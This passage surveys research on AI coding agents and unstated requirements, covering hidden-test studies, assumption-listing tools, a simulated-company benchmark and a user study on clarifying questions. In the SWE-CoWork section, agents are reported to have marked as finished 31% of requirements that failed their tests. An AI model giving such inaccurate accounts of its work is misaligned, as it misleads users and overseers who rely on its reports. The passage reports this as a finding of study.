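Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured how often the resulting code breaks requirements that the model never saw. They took 49 HumanEval problems, removed some of the requirements from each description and turned those into hidden tests. The model received the shortened description and one visible test, and wrote five programs. For each problem, Haing and colleagues calculated

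intent violation rate = programs that fail a hidden test / programs that pass the visible test

counting only programs that pass the visible test in both numbers. The average was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1, although more than 92% of each model's programs passed the visible test. With so few problems, the difference between the models could be chance.

One shortened description reads "Return the unique elements in a list." The visible test requires [-2, 4, 6] for [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6], which shows that one copy of each repeated number should stay. But that input is already sorted, so neither the description nor the test shows that the result must be sorted. Every program that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. In another problem, the hidden requirement was to list a number's prime factors in ascending order, and every program met it because the usual method finds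 the smallest factors first.

Other hidden requirements were almost impossible to guess. One function had to swap capital and small letters, but reverse the text if it contained no letters, so that "1234" became "4321". A rate of 54.5% therefore reflects what Haing and colleagues removed as much as it reflects the models. They also point out that one person decided what counted as the intent for each problem.

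Their results also reveal a weakness in TiCoder's method, which looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree. For more than 90% of the problems, either all the programs that passed the visible test met the hidden requirements or none did. If every candidate returns "1234" unchanged, a test with that input scores 0, so the method gives no reason to ask the user about it. TiCoder's questions can settle ambiguities that divide the candidates, but they will usually miss an assumption that all of them share.

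### Stating assumptions instead of asking

Wu's tool, AssumptionMiner, examines one finished program and lists the choices that the request left open, so it doesn't depend on disagreement. Wu counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the program behaves as if it were true, and another choice would also have fitted the request but led to different behaviour.

Wu gives the example of a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o answered with seven lines of code that do several things the request didn't specify. For the list [4, 7, 1, 8] and the target 15, such a program returns [1, 3], the positions of 7 and 8 (counting from 0), rather than the numbers themselves. It returns only the first pair it finds, or an empty list if there is none, and it uses extra memory to save time.

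A developer can confirm or change each assumption, and AssumptionMiner then rewrites only the code that depends on it. Wu tested it on 180 tasks with 676 known assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. The best combination of freely available models scored 0.82 on F1, a measure that falls both when a tool misses real assumptions and when it reports false ones. When each reported assumption also had to name the same decision as the reference list, the best score was 0.66. If both kinds of error were equally common, the tool would miss about a third of the real assumptions, and about a third of those it reported would be wrong.

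Those scores measure the quality of the list, not whether anyone can use it. In another of Wu's examples, a program for logging in to a website stores passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can easily break. A security engineer who read "passwords are hashed with MD5" would change it, but someone who can't program might confirm it, even though they don't want their customers' passwords stolen. Telling them that a thief could recover the passwords would let them answer from what they know.

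### Requirements scattered among colleagues

In larger organisations, no single person may know everything a program has to do. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that Xinping Lei and colleagues published in November 2026, places an agent in a simulated software company. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real project. The requirements for each assignment are divided among 26 simulated colleagues, and some of the requirements conflict.

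The two best agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Completing an assignment presumably means passing all its tests. If each test had an independent 63% chance of passing, an agent would pass six out of six only about 6% of the time. The agents may therefore have done fairly good work on most requirements despite the low completion rate, though a customer might still be unable to use the result.

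Part of the problem was how Opus asked questions. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held, because it stopped asking too soon or asked for too little.

Asking better questions would not have been enough, however. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received the full requirements at the start, their test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments than before. By the same arithmetic, an increase from 63% to 79% should have raised the completion rate for an assignment with six tests from 6% to 24%. The lack of any increase suggests that nearly every assignment contained something the agents couldn't build even when they knew about it. The agents also judged their own work poorly, since 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests.

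### Users who approve wrong answers

If an agent asks a few sensible questions, its user may feel understood and check its work less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, using everyday decisions instead of code. In one scenario, participants had to choose a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half first answered two questions from the assistant, such as whether they would rather fit the lock themselves, while the other half received a recommendation immediately.

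Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement still visible on the screen. For example, a faulty recommendation might be for a lock that the buyer could fit themselves, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
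| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty recommendations. The gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed, at 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people were about as good at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones. But they accepted more faulty recommendations, especially when the fault concerned a subject the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere).

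Participants didn't have to use the lock they chose, and users with more at stake might check more carefully. The recommendations also followed people's answers, so Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people became less careful because they were asked questions or because the recommendations suited them better. Still, the same thing could easily happen with code. A user who has just told an agent to keep one copy of each customer number may not notice that the program has also changed the order of the list. If an agent asks questions first, the user's approval at the end is weaker evidence that the program is right, and a check against the requirements they stated earlier becomes more useful.

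### Do users reveal what they want or decide it on the spot?

Suppose a user answers a question from TiCoder by saying that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]. They may have wanted that from the beginning, in which case the question revealed it. Or they may not have thought about repeated numbers before, and decided only when they saw the example.

Users can make mistakes when they report what they already want. The participants who typed 3 for [1, 2, 4, 6] had probably overlooked the words "starting from 0", and rereading the description would have corrected them. A user who is deciding for the first time can't make this kind of mistake, because they have no earlier wish to misreport.

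In the Aporia study, one participant had to decide whether a paper could have more than three reviewers. Aporia showed them that the existing code already had a limit of three. The participant said they would normally have decided against a limit, but kept it because the code had one. Without seeing that code, the same person would probably have asked for a different program and been just as entitled to call it correct. Another participant first assumed that the site's administrators reviewed all the papers, but after some thought concluded that anyone could be a reviewer.

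These cases are consistent with the claim that users set the criteria, since the participants made both decisions. But they also show that whoever writes the questions can influence the criteria. An experimenter could measure this influence by showing the existing code to only half the participants and comparing the answers. When someone clicks "yes" without thinking, the tool records a decision, even though the click neither reveals a wish nor forms one.

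In most benchmarks with simulated users, the user only reveals requirements that were fixed in advance. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), the simulated user knows the whole task from the start, opens with a vague overview and mentions missing requirements one at a time as the code makes them relevant. The agents in *ICAE-Bench* (2026) build whole projects from vague requirements and can question a simulated user who answers from prepared records. An agent that does well on such tests is good at extracting a fixed list of requirements, but it may not be good at helping someone who has no such list. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) comes closer to that situation by letting some simulated users change their requirements. In a preliminary test with 11 tasks, agents broke working code more often when they worked for these users or for users whose demands had no clear limits.

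### When to ask and when to infer

Questions take up people's time. If an agent's best guess has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong guess takes up L minutes and a question takes up q minutes, asking is worthwhile when p × L > q. For a question that takes one minute and a mistake that takes two hours to repair, p only has to exceed 1/120, or about 0.8%. At Wu's average of 3.8 assumptions per task, asking about every assumption in a program with 50 such functions would mean about 190 questions and take more than three hours. Many would concern details the user doesn't care about, such as how a function uses memory, where L is close to zero.

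An agent can often find the answer to a question in the project itself. If a project's other search functions all return an empty list when they find nothing, a new one probably should too. But a common pattern can be a copied mistake, as Engler and colleagues found in Linux.

The blog post *DevIntent and the Implicit Intent Violation Problem* recommends that teams also write their conventions in a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read before they start work. One of the post's sample rules requires functions to return collections in ascending order unless their documentation says otherwise. This rule would have fixed the "unique elements" problem, but it would also make an agent sort the output of `keep_one`, which is wrong for a user who wants the numbers in their original order. Dang and colleagues showed that agents often break a project's written rules even when they have the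 location of those rules.

An agent can't infer some requirements from a project. For example, no convention or earlier choice would lead it to reverse text because the text contains no letters. The user has to mention that rule, and may not think of it until they type in "1234" and see it come back unchanged.
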